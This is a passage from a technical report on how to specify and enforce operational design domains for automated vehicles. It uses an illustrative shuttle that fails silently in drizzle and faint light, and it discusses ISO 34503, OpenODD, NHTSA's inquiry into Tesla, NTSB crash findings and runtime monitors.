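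If this is accurate, a cheaper set of sensors can have a wider domain. Waymo attributes the improvement to better parts. Its new 17-megapixel camera costs about the same as an ordinary car camera and can cover the view of two 8-megapixel cameras in the same detail. Putting more pixels on a chip of the same size usually leaves less light for each, which would be a disadvantage at dusk, but Waymo reports better sensitivity in low light. The company also moved more of the processing onto its own chips and uses cleaning systems to keep water and dirt off the sensors. It can match the components to the ODD by fitting different parts for different regions, such as other cleaning equipment in cold climates.

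Waymo removed mostly cameras and kept all three types of sensor, so lidar and radar can still reveal a camera's error. Tesla, by contrast, removed its only sensor of one type. The comparison supports a narrower version of the cost argument, that removing a whole type of sensor is riskier than removing duplicates. It is not conclusive, because the two companies' vehicles differ in almost every other respect and the claims about weather come from Waymo. A proper test would measure detection distance for both generations in the same rain and darkness.

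Waymo's service still has weather limits. On 18 November 2026, the company suspended it in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Several vehicles had already caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later the company paused the service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the second pause to storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official advice against unnecessary travel.

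These pauses show an operator restricting use to match the conditions, contrary to the third premise. They are not evidence that the smaller set of sensors narrowed the ODD, since floods can stop vehicles whose sensors are working well. Floods and storms are easy to forecast, and operators readily notice a stuck vehicle, but they get no such warning when a cheaper camera begins to miss people in drizzle.

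## Writing down the conditions a system cannot recognise

The shuttle gives no warning in drizzle, so its written ODD has to name drizzle. Everyday phrases such as "good weather" and "not in heavy rain" don't name it.

### Why "good weather" is not a specification

Definitions of heavy rain differ. AVSC, a consortium of carmakers and ride-hailing companies, defines it as more than 7.6 mm/h in its guide to describing ODDs (AVSC, 2020). On the World Meteorological Organization's scale, it starts at 10 mm/h. If the shuttle's ODD excluded "heavy rain", one dispatcher could stop the service at 8 mm/h while another kept it running, and both would be following the document. The shuttle could also run in any light rain, which caused sixty times as many silent failures as heavy rain in the earlier example.

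A usable statement has a stricter form, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* defines as an attribute, a relation such as "=" or "<", and a value. "Illuminance ≥ 20 lux" and "weather = good" both fit this form, but nobody can evaluate the second until someone defines how to establish whether the weather is good at a given time and place.

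AVSC says that a developer may write "moderate rain" so that the public knows roughly when the service will run. The label describes how much the rain obstructs the sensors and doesn't imply that the vehicle measures rainfall. But AVSC also says that a Level 4 vehicle's ODD must use terms the system can identify or infer, because the vehicle is responsible for staying inside it. A label meant for passengers therefore needs a second, measurable version for the vehicle.

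AVSC's guide includes a sample ODD, an illustration and not a real service, for central Detroit "during daylight hours in fair weather". A table adds detail, but some conditions are still unclear:

- Mist and the thickest fog, with visibility below 61 metres, are outside the ODD. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres appears in neither column.
- Light rain is inside. Drizzle, which AVSC defines separately as drops smaller than half a millimetre, is not mentioned. AVSC notes that drizzle smears on a dirty windscreen while rain washes the dirt away, so drizzle could be the harder condition for a camera.
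- Daylight means that the sun is at or above the horizon. AVSC's own list of light levels gives about 107 lux for a very dark day, a hundredth of full daylight.

### Inclusions, exclusions and conditions

The standard behind the usual list of attributes, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, also covers the format of an ODD. It provides for statements that include a condition, exclude one, or make one depend on another. The shuttle needs all of them (illustrative figures):

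| Kind of statement | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | The mapped streets are inside the ODD |
| Exclusion | The bridge is outside the ODD |
| Conditional | In light rain at 5 to 20 lux, speed must not exceed 45 km/h |

Conditional statements matter most for silent failures, because the limits on light, rain and speed depend on one another. ISO's example is a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A statement can also include a time limit, such as two minutes in heavy rain. The shuttle's engineers could use a time limit to cover the period after drizzle stops, when drops remain on the lens.

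Under ISO's rules, a short ODD tends to be a broad one. A writer who names a general attribute must ensure that the ODD also includes everything below it in the hierarchy, so an ODD that lists "rainfall" permits rain of every intensity. Naming a zone also includes everything in it that the writer doesn't explicitly exclude, so "the town centre" includes an alley with broken street lamps.

ISO illustrates the need for detail with a system that can handle only light rain (below 2.5 mm/h). The 2022 draft of the standard said that the ODD of such a system "shall" be specified at this level of detail. The final text uses "should", which in standards language marks a recommendation, but ISO still requires an objective measurement for every attribute.

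Similarly, the draft says the system "shall" be aware of the attributes' current values, while the final text says it "will" be. But the final text also says that the system or a dispatcher "shall be able to compare" current conditions with the ODD, so a limit on light rain that neither the shuttle nor its dispatcher can check appears to break the standard.

BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), a free British guide to the standard, explains the grammar in more detail and adds examples. The draft of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* is scoped to include detailed examples of how rainfall varies in space and time, which would help in describing a shower that crosses half the shuttle's route. Its scope excludes monitoring requirements, as ISO's does.

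### Attributes that nobody mentions

An ODD also needs a rule for attributes it does not list. A restrictive ODD excludes them, while a permissive one includes them. Drizzle and 100-metre fog would therefore be outside the ODD in the Detroit example if it were restrictive and inside it if it were permissive.

ASAM recommends the restrictive rule for an ODD as a whole. One reason is that SAE International's definition covers conditions a system is "specifically designed" for, and designers cannot specifically design for a condition they have not thought of. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* explains that writers can also set the rule for individual attributes. The shuttle's ODD could be permissive about the colour of parked cars and restrictive about anything that affects light or the lens.

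Default values can weaken a restrictive ODD. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a restrictive ODD template built in a configuration language developed by Apple. The software can reject a value outside its permitted range, such as a lane width of 5 metres where the template allows 2.7 to 3.2. Writers have to fill in only the attributes that have no default. This saves work, but if the template permitted light rain by default, that permission could enter the shuttle's ODD without anyone having considered it. Attributes linked to silent failures should therefore have no default, so that the software cannot produce an ODD until someone has chosen their values.

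### What OpenODD adds

A computer cannot reliably compare two ODDs written in ordinary prose. ASAM (2022) published a concept for its machine-readable format, OpenODD, and version 1.0.0 followed on 3 April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in the text format YAML or in a language for test scenarios, and translate it between these formats. OpenODD can also describe the target operational domain and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

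An example in the concept paper shows why this is useful. Cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow are expected in a city, but a vehicle's ODD covers none of them, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there. The shuttle's council could make the same comparison before signing a contract.

Another example combines a motorway ODD for speeds up to 130 km/h in sunshine with an urban ODD for speeds up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. The combined ODD permits rain only on urban roads. Merging the lists attribute by attribute would have permitted driving at 130 km/h on a motorway in rain.

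The format requires a yes-or-no answer for every situation, even when the measurement is uncertain. AVSC advises developers to allow for measurement error when they set thresholds. For example, if the shuttle has to slow down below 5 lux and its light meter can read 10% too high, it should slow down whenever the reading is below 5.5 lux.

A computer can check a badly chosen limit as easily as a good one. The statement "light rain: inside" is valid in OpenODD whether or not a shuttle's camera works in light rain. To judge the limit, a reader needs to know how the camera fails, whether the shuttle detects the failure, and what tests support the limit.

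### The questions in NHTSA's letter to Tesla

NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, part of its investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), is a useful model for recording the conditions a system cannot recognise. Many of the letter's questions concern what FSD can recognise.

Request 7 sorts conditions by the system's response. For each version of the system since 2020, NHTSA asks Tesla which reduced visibility conditions

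- may diminish its ability to detect things and project a path;
- it recognises, while continuing to drive;
- it recognises, and then hands control to the driver;
- it cannot recognise.

A system may fail silently when a condition reduces its capability and it cannot recognise that condition. Engineers can identify such conditions by testing.

For conditions that lead to a handover, NHTSA also asks how much time passes between the first appearance of reduced visibility and its recognition, from recognition to a decision and to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement. Suppose, for illustration, that a car travelling at 100 km/h takes 2 seconds to recognise fog and another 0.5 seconds to issue an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond. The car travels 111 metres in those 4 seconds, and another 64 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If the driver can see only 100 metres ahead on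 entering the fog, the alert comes too late to avoid a stopped car at that distance.

NHTSA also requests evidence. In Request 8, it asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object and the maximum distance at which it can classify one, both in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Request 15 covers the software models that trigger the warnings, including the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust and the number of times each model missed degraded conditions (false negatives). The false negative count could help to estimate a(c), the share of inadequately handled encounters with a timely alert.

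In Request 16, NHTSA asks Tesla how it reduced false alarms in poor visibility and whether the changes led to more misses. The agency gave Tesla six more weeks to answer because the company needed time to locate and compile the supporting studies (NHTSA, 2026). A manufacturer could answer such a question faster if it linked each change to its evidence at the time.

### What the letter's definition leaves out

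NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes anything the vehicle can clear, and a footnote adds that "general rain and darkness may be cleared". Request 8 therefore does not ask for detection distances at night or in rain.

This definition makes sense for an investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust, but a manufacturer that copied it into an ODD could overlook the conditions that matter most for the shuttle. Wipers clear the glass in front of a windscreen camera, but not a camera on the side of the car, and in drizzle, drops collect between wipes. Headlights cast little light on a pedestrian stepping in from the side, and they make no difference to reflections from a wet road. In the tests by AAA and IIHS, several cars hit pedestrian dummies at night with their headlights on. A vehicle's equipment can therefore work properly and still not clear the condition enough for the detector.

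The definition also treats similar conditions differently. According to the footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera, yet NHTSA asks for detection distances in glare. The same reasoning would support asking about rain and darkness. "May be cleared" could also be read more broadly, so that rain counts whenever the wipers fail to clear it, but Tesla would have to choose that reading.

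For an ODD, a better definition would be any condition in which the system performs below what safety requires, even with wipers, headlights and exposure control. For the shuttle, this means any condition in which its detection distance is shorter than its stopping distance.

### The fields of an entry

Each condition that reduces performance can have its own entry in the ODD. No standard prescribes the template below, which draws on the standards, guides and regulator's questions discussed here and on the earlier findings about evidence and assumptions.

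| Field | What to write | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Attribute, unit, range, and where to measure it | ISO |
| Function affected | The task that gets worse | Function analysis |
| Component responsible | Sensor, mounting and software version | Tests on changed cameras |
| Form of the failure | What the component outputs when it fails | ISO 21448; mining guide |
| Does the system detect it? | Yes or no, how quickly, and how often in time | NHTSA |
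| Evidence | Type and number of tests, and the error rate they support | Patel and Jung; NATO standard |
| Who or what must detect it instead | Another sensor, the map or a dispatcher | ISO; AVSC |
| Required response | Slow down, stop or stay off the road | ISO |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the entry to hold | Heyn and colleagues |

Two of these ideas come from outside the car industry, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* describes both. A mining industry guide to collision avoidance starts from unwanted events, such as a vehicle approaching a person. For each operating situation, it sets out the system's expected behaviour, the ways it can fail and the environmental conditions that affect it. A NATO standard for predicting where military vehicles can drive lets analysts label each terrain value as measured, inferred or notional, and state its uncertainty.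 Using the same labels in an operational design domain would show readers whether a statement about drizzle was a guess or a test result.

Each entry also needs a unique identifier, a status, a level of criticality, a clear scope and an owner, which Skoglund and colleagues take from the car industry's functional safety standard. They also recommend version control that records why each change was made and who approved it. The owner matters because Heyn and colleagues found that assumptions were undocumented and function developers were absent. If an engineer who trained the detector owns the entry on drizzle, they would have to approve any change to that entry.

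### Two entries for the shuttle

The entries below are for the shuttle with its original camera. All the figures are illustrative. A detection is "late" if the shuttle is closer to the pedestrian than the distance in the entry when it detects them.

| Field | Faint light | Light rain after dark |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, status, criticality | L-01, approved, high | R-01, open, high |
| Scope and owner | All mapped streets; pedestrian detection team | All mapped streets; pedestrian detection team |
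| Condition | Dry road and lens; 1 to 5 lux on a vertical surface 1.5 m above the road | Rain below 2.5 mm/h, or drops still on the lens; 5 to 20 lux, measured the same way |
| Function affected | Detecting pedestrians | Detecting pedestrians |
| Component responsible | Front camera in its production housing; detector version 3.2 | The same, with the wiper at its normal setting |
| Form of the failure | No box, or a score below 0.5, for an adult in dark clothing more than 15 m away; the list of objects still arrives on time | The same beyond 28 m, with drops blurring or hiding the person |
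| Does the system detect it? | No. The camera raises its gain, so image brightness looks normal. No timely alert in 40 runs staged to cause late detection | Rarely. The blockage check responds to mud but seldom to drops. Timely alert in 4 of 40 staged runs |
| Evidence | Measured: 400 independent encounters, none late. Supports a late-detection rate below 1% | Measured, but too little: 40 independent encounters, none late. Supports a rate below 10% |
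| Who or what must detect it instead | A light meter on the shuttle; the town's reports of failed street lamps | A rain sensor and a light meter; a dispatcher with weather radar |
| Required response | At most 35 km/h; no operation below 1 lux | No operation yet. At most 45 km/h after 368 encounters with no late detection |
| Assumptions | Headlights work; lens passes at least 90% of the light; clothing reflects at least 4%; nobody hidden by parked vehicles; reaction in 0.5 s; braking at 5 m/s² | The same, but braking at 4 m/s² |

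The speed limits follow from the stopping-distance formula. At 36 km/h on a dry road, the shuttle travels 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so it stops in exactly 15 metres. The entry rounds this speed down to 35 km/h. In light rain, the 28 metres allow about 47 km/h, which the entry rounds down to 45 km/h.

The evidence field changes the decision about rain. The entry bars the shuttle from driving in light rain after dark until the team has tested more, because 40 encounters are too few to support a limit of 1%. The engineers would have permitted those conditions at 45 km/h if they had considered only the detection distance. The service loses about 140 hours a year while the exclusion lasts, and the manufacturer may press for a quicker decision. If the manufacturer accepts a limit of 10%, the entry will show who accepted it.

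Under a restrictive rule, light rain at 1 to 5 lux is outside the ODD because no entry covers it. Light rain in daylight and twilight needs separate entries, because the detection distance differs and the team may have more evidence.

### What different readers need

ASAM lists the needs of different users of an ODD. A development engineer wants clear criteria for detecting that the vehicle is leaving its ODD, for example, and a regulator wants a version that people can read and exchange. AVSC likewise expects the level of detail to vary with the audience. For the shuttle's entry on light rain, the versions might differ like this:

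| Reader | Main question | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What must I build or test? | The whole entry, with thresholds, software versions and raw results |
| Regulator | Does the evidence support the limit? | The entry, the rate of timely alerts, a history of changes and a comparison with conditions in the town |
| Operator | May the shuttle leave now? | "No trips after dark if the radar shows any rain on the route" |
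| Driver of a car with the same camera | What must I do myself? | "After dark in drizzle, this car may not brake for people in dark clothing, and it may not warn you" |

The shuttle has no driver, so the last row applies to a car with a similar system and a person in charge. A driver can tell that it is dark and drizzling, but not whether a street has 20 lux. The simpler wording should rule out every condition that the measured limit rules out. The operator's rule, for instance, also stops the shuttle in rain on brightly lit streets, which is inconvenient but safe. If each short version includes the entry's identifier, an operator who questions the rule can find the evidence for it.

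A warning in the manual does not replace an alert, because the driver has to remember the warning at the right moment. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla how it tells customers about the limits of FSD in reduced visibility and how well it thinks they understand those limits. It also asks for a list of all alerts, including what triggers each one and whether the driver can switch it off.

Drivers also learn about a system from advertising. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". For each, NHTSA asks whether the statement matches what Tesla designed the system to do and, separately, what Tesla has shown it can do. Drivers can come to treat posts like this as an informal ODD that is far wider than the written one.

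### Legal duties to disclose limits

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty close to the template, but it does not apply directly to road vehicles. Under Article 13, the instructions for use that providers supply with high-risk AI systems must describe the limits of the systems' performance, including known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks to health and safety. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both dates. For vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws, the Act instead requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing later vehicle rules.

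EU Regulation 2022/1426, from August 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, including shuttles on fixed routes. The manufacturer has to describe the ODD to the approval authority and provide an operating manual. UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems has been in force since September 2024 in countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to tell drivers what the system can and cannot do. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

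US federal guidance is voluntary. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, as quoted by AVSC, suggests that developers describe their ODD in a public safety self-assessment. California's 2018 rules for putting driverless vehicles into service went further. They required manufacturers to identify common conditions, such as fog and wet roads, in which their vehicles could not operate reliably, and to certify that the vehicles would not drive themselves in those conditions.

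These duties mainly cover limits the manufacturer knows about. AVSC argues that outsiders cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing, so manufacturers have to describe it in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators. This is a good argument for disclosure, but if outsiders cannot test the complete ODD, a regulator may also find it hard to notice when a description overstates it. It would help if manufacturers also had to disclose the evidence behind each limit.

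### A published ODD

The published conditions for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot show how little a public ODD may contain. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved it for use on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and weather "determined to impact performance".

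The speed limit and the list of highways are easy to check, but "heavy rain" is not defined by a rainfall rate. Light rain is covered, if at all, only by the exclusion of weather that affects performance. That exclusion is circular because it rules out whatever turns out to be a problem, without specifying the conditions or who identifies them. It works only if the system recognises every such condition. Otherwise, it puts the resulting failures outside the ODD only after they have happened.

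A public summary does not show everything engineers know. Mercedes-Benz has described a moisture sensor in the car's wheel housing, so the vehicle may apply a far more exact limit on wet roads than the permit does. But a driver who reads only the public conditions cannot tell whether Drive Pilot would detect that drizzle had reduced its performance. The daylight limit does at least exclude the shuttle's most difficult combination, light rain after dark, and it can be checked with a clock and a map.

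### Can unknown failures be listed?

One objection is that nobody can write an entry for the most dangerous silent failures, because nobody has discovered them. ASAM regards an ODD as complete only relative to a chosen list of attributes, and that list can always grow.

The restrictive rule places any unlisted condition outside the ODD by default, which solves part of the problem. Taken literally, though, it would exclude every real street, because each has some feature that no list mentions. In practice, the rule applies to listed attributes to which the writer has given no value. If the list has no attribute for reflections from wet tram rails, the shuttle has nothing to compare with its ODD and will keep driving. The rule cannot stop the vehicle in that case, although it may settle who was responsible after a crash.

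However, people know about many failures that the vehicle cannot detect, and the conditions that cause them are worth listing in the ODD even if others remain undiscovered. These entries also help engineers investigate accidents. If the shuttle hits someone in drizzle, they can check whether the ODD left out drizzle, gave the wrong limit for it, or gave a correct limit that the shuttle exceeded.

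Engineers can also estimate how often undiscovered types of failure will appear. In a method known as the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next encounter reveals a new type is roughly

P(new type) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of failure types seen exactly once. Suppose the shuttle's team finds twelve types of late detection in 10,000 test encounters, and five of them occurred only once. The chance of a new type in the next encounter is then about 5 in 10,000. If the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians a day, the team should expect a new type about every ten days, which is a strong reason to keep testing before carrying passengers (illustrative figures).

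The estimate is valid only if the test encounters resemble those in service, so tests run only in summer would provide no evidence about December. The estimate also depends on a separate record of the people present. The ODD could include the estimate in an entry for unlisted conditions, with the dates and places of the tests, an owner, and a rate of new failures above which the operator suspends the service.

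## Enforcing a limit the system cannot see

The shuttle's ODD entry for faint light relies on a light meter, and its entry for light rain relies on a rain sensor, a light meter and a dispatcher. Neither entry affects how the shuttle runs until the manufacturer fits the sensors and the operator staffs the control room.

### Detecting an ODD exit

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions measured by a vehicle's sensors satisfy the written ODD specification. A computer can easily make this comparison, but measuring the conditions is harder, and the paper notes that methods for doing so remain largely unstandardised.

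*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of driverless trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. To argue that such a truck is safe when it leaves its ODD, the developer has to show that the truck measures the snowfall correctly, classifies the situation as an exit, and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

If any of these steps fails, the limit is not enforced, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. Suppose the shuttle recognises light rain in 95% of cases, compares it correctly with the ODD in 99.9%, and slows or stops as required in 99%. (All the shuttle's figures are illustrative.) It then responds properly in about 94% of cases, and most of the failures come from not recognising the rain.

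Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often trucks in service fail to detect snowfall. If the rate is too high, the manufacturer may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors. Counting these failures requires a separate record of the weather, just as counting missed pedestrians requires a separate record of which pedestrians were present.

A vehicle can also become unsafe at the moment conditions change. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, gives the example of a car following another on a motorway. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. When rain starts, that distance may suddenly be too short. Fraunhofer derives limits for the braking capacity the car needs and for the time it may take to restore a safe distance. These limits determine whether the car can keep driving or must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

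### Rain and light sensors

A light meter contains a photodiode, which produces a current roughly proportional to the light that falls on it. A typical windscreen rain sensor shines infrared light into the glass at an angle that makes dry glass reflect it back. A drop on the glass lets some of the light escape, and the sensor measures the loss. Neither device uses the camera's image, so an image that causes the pedestrian detector to make an error does not affect either reading.

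A rain sensor measures water on its own patch of glass, but the drops that affect the camera are on its lens, and the two can differ if the camera has a separate housing. Some instruments are also too slow for a vehicle. A common type of rain gauge has a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain, so in drizzle of 1 mm/h the first tip comes after 12 minutes.

Suppose the shuttle's sensor averages its readings and needs 20 seconds to report rain. At 50 km/h, the shuttle meanwhile travels

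13.9 m/s × 20 s ≈ 280 m

This is about nine times the 31 metres it needs to stop on a wet road. If it meets 200 pedestrians, spread evenly over a sixteen-hour day, it has about a 7% chance of meeting one during those 20 seconds.

A 20-second delay hardly matters at dusk, because daylight falls by a factor of about 100 over 40 minutes of twilight, or only 4% in 20 seconds. But when the shuttle turns into a street where the lamps have failed, the light can drop by far more than 4% within a second or two. Anyone who sets a required reaction time therefore has to state which change it applies to.

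Averaging over a shorter period would speed up the response, but a splash from a puddle could then count as rain. The shuttle could instead slow down at the first sign of water and speed up again if the next readings are dry. Ryan and McDermid ask whether a single brief departure from a model's real operating domain, or even fairly frequent ones, may be tolerable. For the shuttle, that depends on whether it could meet a pedestrian while outside that domain.

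### Clocks, maps and forecasts

The simplest way to keep the shuttle out of the dark is to stop the service at sunset. Anyone can calculate sunset times years in advance, so the rule needs no light meter and still works if the camera fails. However, it does not cover storm clouds that darken the street in the afternoon, and it stops the shuttle after sunset even on well-lit streets where the detector works.

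Maps work well for enforcing limits on where a system operates. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford cars. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), praises Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped roads, because the restriction does not depend on drivers obeying it.

One of the crashes also shows that a map can exclude only the conditions it contains. In Philadelphia, a Ford in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stationary car and pushed it into another. Both of the other drivers died. The road was within the system's geographic domain, and Ford had not designed the system to slow down or require more attention from the driver in work zones. The NTSB blames several failings of the driver, including impairment,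 speeding and probable phone use, so the map restriction was not the main problem.

Forecasts can warn of rain, but a shower may miss the town or arrive early. Light rain after dark makes up about 140 of the shuttle's service hours a year. If the dispatcher relied on a forecast that predicted 80% of those hours, the shuttle would still drive in the other 28. Weather radar would reduce that number because it detects rain that is already falling, though it may miss light drizzle close to the ground.

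### Comparisons between sensors and over time

A lidar that detects a pedestrian the camera missed helps only if the vehicle responds to the disagreement. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), Tesla's emergency braking required the radar and the camera to agree. The camera did not track the lorry consistently, its output never matched the radar's, and the car did not brake.

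Such a rule produces fewer false alarms but more misses. A different rule might not have saved the driver in Delray Beach, though, because Tesla had not designed the braking system for crossing traffic.

With a single camera, a monitor can compare the detector's current output with its earlier output. In one simulated drive in *Taming Silent Failures*, the vehicle turned a corner into low sun, and the monitor raised a warning because a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from the output without leaving the area. This check works for sudden glare. In steady drizzle at dusk, however, the detector may never have found the pedestrian, so the monitor would have no disappearance to detect.

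That monitor missed two of the 31 silent failures because its rules covered confidence and consistency but not what went wrong in those runs. The paper calls this "a specification gap, not a monitor failure". The distinction helps an engineer decide what to repair, but the vehicle gave no warning in either run.

### Learned monitors in mild conditions

A learned monitor is a trained model that scores how unfamiliar or degraded the input is, based on the camera image or the detector's internal values. The system raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The monitor needs no extra sensor and can react to conditions nobody thought to list. For the shuttle, it would have to react to drizzle as well as downpours.

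Most recent evidence suggests that mild degradation is harder to detect than severe degradation. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an object detector's internal features to separate clean images from degraded ones. For most types of image damage, the monitor separated them better as the damage grew stronger. Training on artificial weather effects also helped it recognise real heavy weather.

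A monitor can miss few failures overall but many of those that occur in mild conditions. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) tested a monitor for a model that outlines structures in surgical images, with image damage at five levels of severity. With one threshold for all levels, the monitor missed 10% of the model's failures overall but 50.5% of those at the mildest level. The overall figure can stay low because failures are more common in badly damaged images. For example, if 100 failures occur in mild conditions and 900 in severe ones, a monitor that misses 50 in each group misses 10% overall but half of those in mild conditions.

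The surgical researchers corrected the imbalance by setting a separate threshold for each level of severity. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a single threshold for a driving detector likewise failed in fog, while separate thresholds for each type of weather kept misses within the limit. But choosing the right threshold requires knowing the weather first. On the shuttle, a rain sensor would have to supply that information, so the learned monitor would no longer be a substitute for the sensor.

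*Lost in Fog* (2026) found the opposite pattern in an experiment on driving models that plan a path and explain it in words. An alarm compared the explanations for a clean image and a disturbed version of it.

| Disturbance | Unsafe events caught | False alarms on safe samples |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Mild image noise | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Severe image noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |

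According to the paper, under severe noise the planned path fails while the model keeps producing coherent explanations that have little to do with safety. Alarms therefore do not always work better in worse conditions, and engineers have to test each one at several levels of severity. This alarm could not run on a vehicle, because it needs a clean image for comparison and a vehicle in fog has none. Even in light fog, it missed almost a quarter of the unsafe events.

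Test results can also overstate how well a monitor detects failures if they combine situations with different failure rates. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that use the internal values of a driving model. On one measure of failure, a monitor scored well overall largely because failures were much more common in some manoeuvres than in others. Within each type of manoeuvre, it was much worse at telling failures from successes. The vehicle's motion and planned path together predicted failures better than the monitor did.

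A shuttle monitor that only recognised rain could score well on a mix of dry and wet recordings. It could enforce an ODD limit on rain, but it could not identify the moments in the rain when the detector is about to miss someone. The audit also suggests comparing any learned monitor with a simple baseline, which for the shuttle would be a rain sensor and a light meter.

A general-purpose model can also describe the scene. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to identify attributes from ISO 34503's list without training them for the task. The output uses the same terms as the ODD, so it is easy to compare with a written limit. But the shuttle's camera automatically brightens its images, which hides darkness from a simple brightness check and may also cause the model to label a dark scene "dry, well lit".

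### A monitor's own operating domain

A learned monitor, like the model it checks, works only in some conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ODD from the part of it that a trained model covers adequately. A detector should flag unfamiliar input in the rest of the ODD, where the vehicle is allowed to drive but the model is unreliable. Whether it does depends on its own training. It can also wrongly reject input, as when SMIRK's detector rejected a construction worker who was inside the ODD.

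Suppose the shuttle's developers train a monitor on the same 2,000 recordings as the pedestrian detector. Only four of those show light rain at night, so the developers have little evidence that either works in that condition. Another model trained on the same recordings to check the monitor would have the same gap. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves learned detectors out of its comparison because each would need its own training and assurance, and would "itself require another ODD".

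A physical sensor avoids much of this regress. Physics determines how the current in a photodiode depends on light, and a technician can check that relationship against a reference instrument. The sensor still has an operating domain, since ice or a leaf can cover it, low sun can saturate it, and extreme temperatures can shift its readings. But these conditions are few enough for engineers to test one by one. The shuttle can also compare the reading with a clock, since a meter that reads 2 lux outdoors at noon is almost certainly covered or broken.

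However, a rain sensor cannot detect whether the detector is missing pedestrians. The claim that the detector works below a certain rain rate comes from earlier tests of one version of the detector with one camera. If a software update changes how the detector handles wet scenes, the sensor will still enforce the old limit accurately, even if that limit is now wrong.

Some failures may also have no simple physical cause that a sensor could measure. The detector may miss a person because their dark coat resembles the hedge behind them, at a light level where it finds everyone else. Ryan and McDermid propose probing a learned model to discover the conditions in which it actually works, then building monitors for those conditions, though they are unsure how feasible this is. The shuttle would probably do best with physical sensors to enforce the limits on rain and light, and a learned monitor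 for what those sensors cannot measure.

### Unclear thresholds and limited computing power

Two Swedish-led interview studies from 2023 suggest practitioners find all of this difficult. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* draws on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. ODDs came up in every interview, and several people mentioned detecting when an ODD applies and when it stops applying. The researchers conclude that both are hard because developers must specify what to detect, how to detect it and how accurately.

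One participant, who works on image quality, said it is very difficult to quantify. Developers can set measurable requirements for properties such as sharpness, the participant said, but these have no simple relationship to how well a learned model performs. Another participant warned that a slight error in one part can completely degrade the whole system. Both remarks suggest that a threshold on a measurable quantity may be a poor guide to the point at which a detector fails.

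*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about safety-critical learning systems. Five had trouble defining what a runtime monitor should measure and what its limits should be. The link between a model's confidence and correct behaviour was especially unclear. One interviewee said that confidence was really important and then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Another could not examine a model's inner workings because the supplier kept the details secret.

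Computing power was another obstacle. An interviewee who works on automated driving said that a monitor must use little memory and processing, and might even need a separate device beside the main computer. This supports the earlier concern that a shuttle with a cheaper processor might have no room for its monitor. The same person said that a second check on detections lowers the share of real objects the system reports.

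Interviewees also objected to relying on the monitor alone for safety. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which could make monitors smaller and faster. Both studies are small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, so the studies are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are. Some practices may also have changed since.

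### False flags and loosened limits

A monitor that is right most of the time can still raise many false flags, because good conditions are much more common than bad ones. Suppose the shuttle's detector is degraded during 8% of operating hours. The monitor flags 95% of that time and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. The share of flagged time that is false is then

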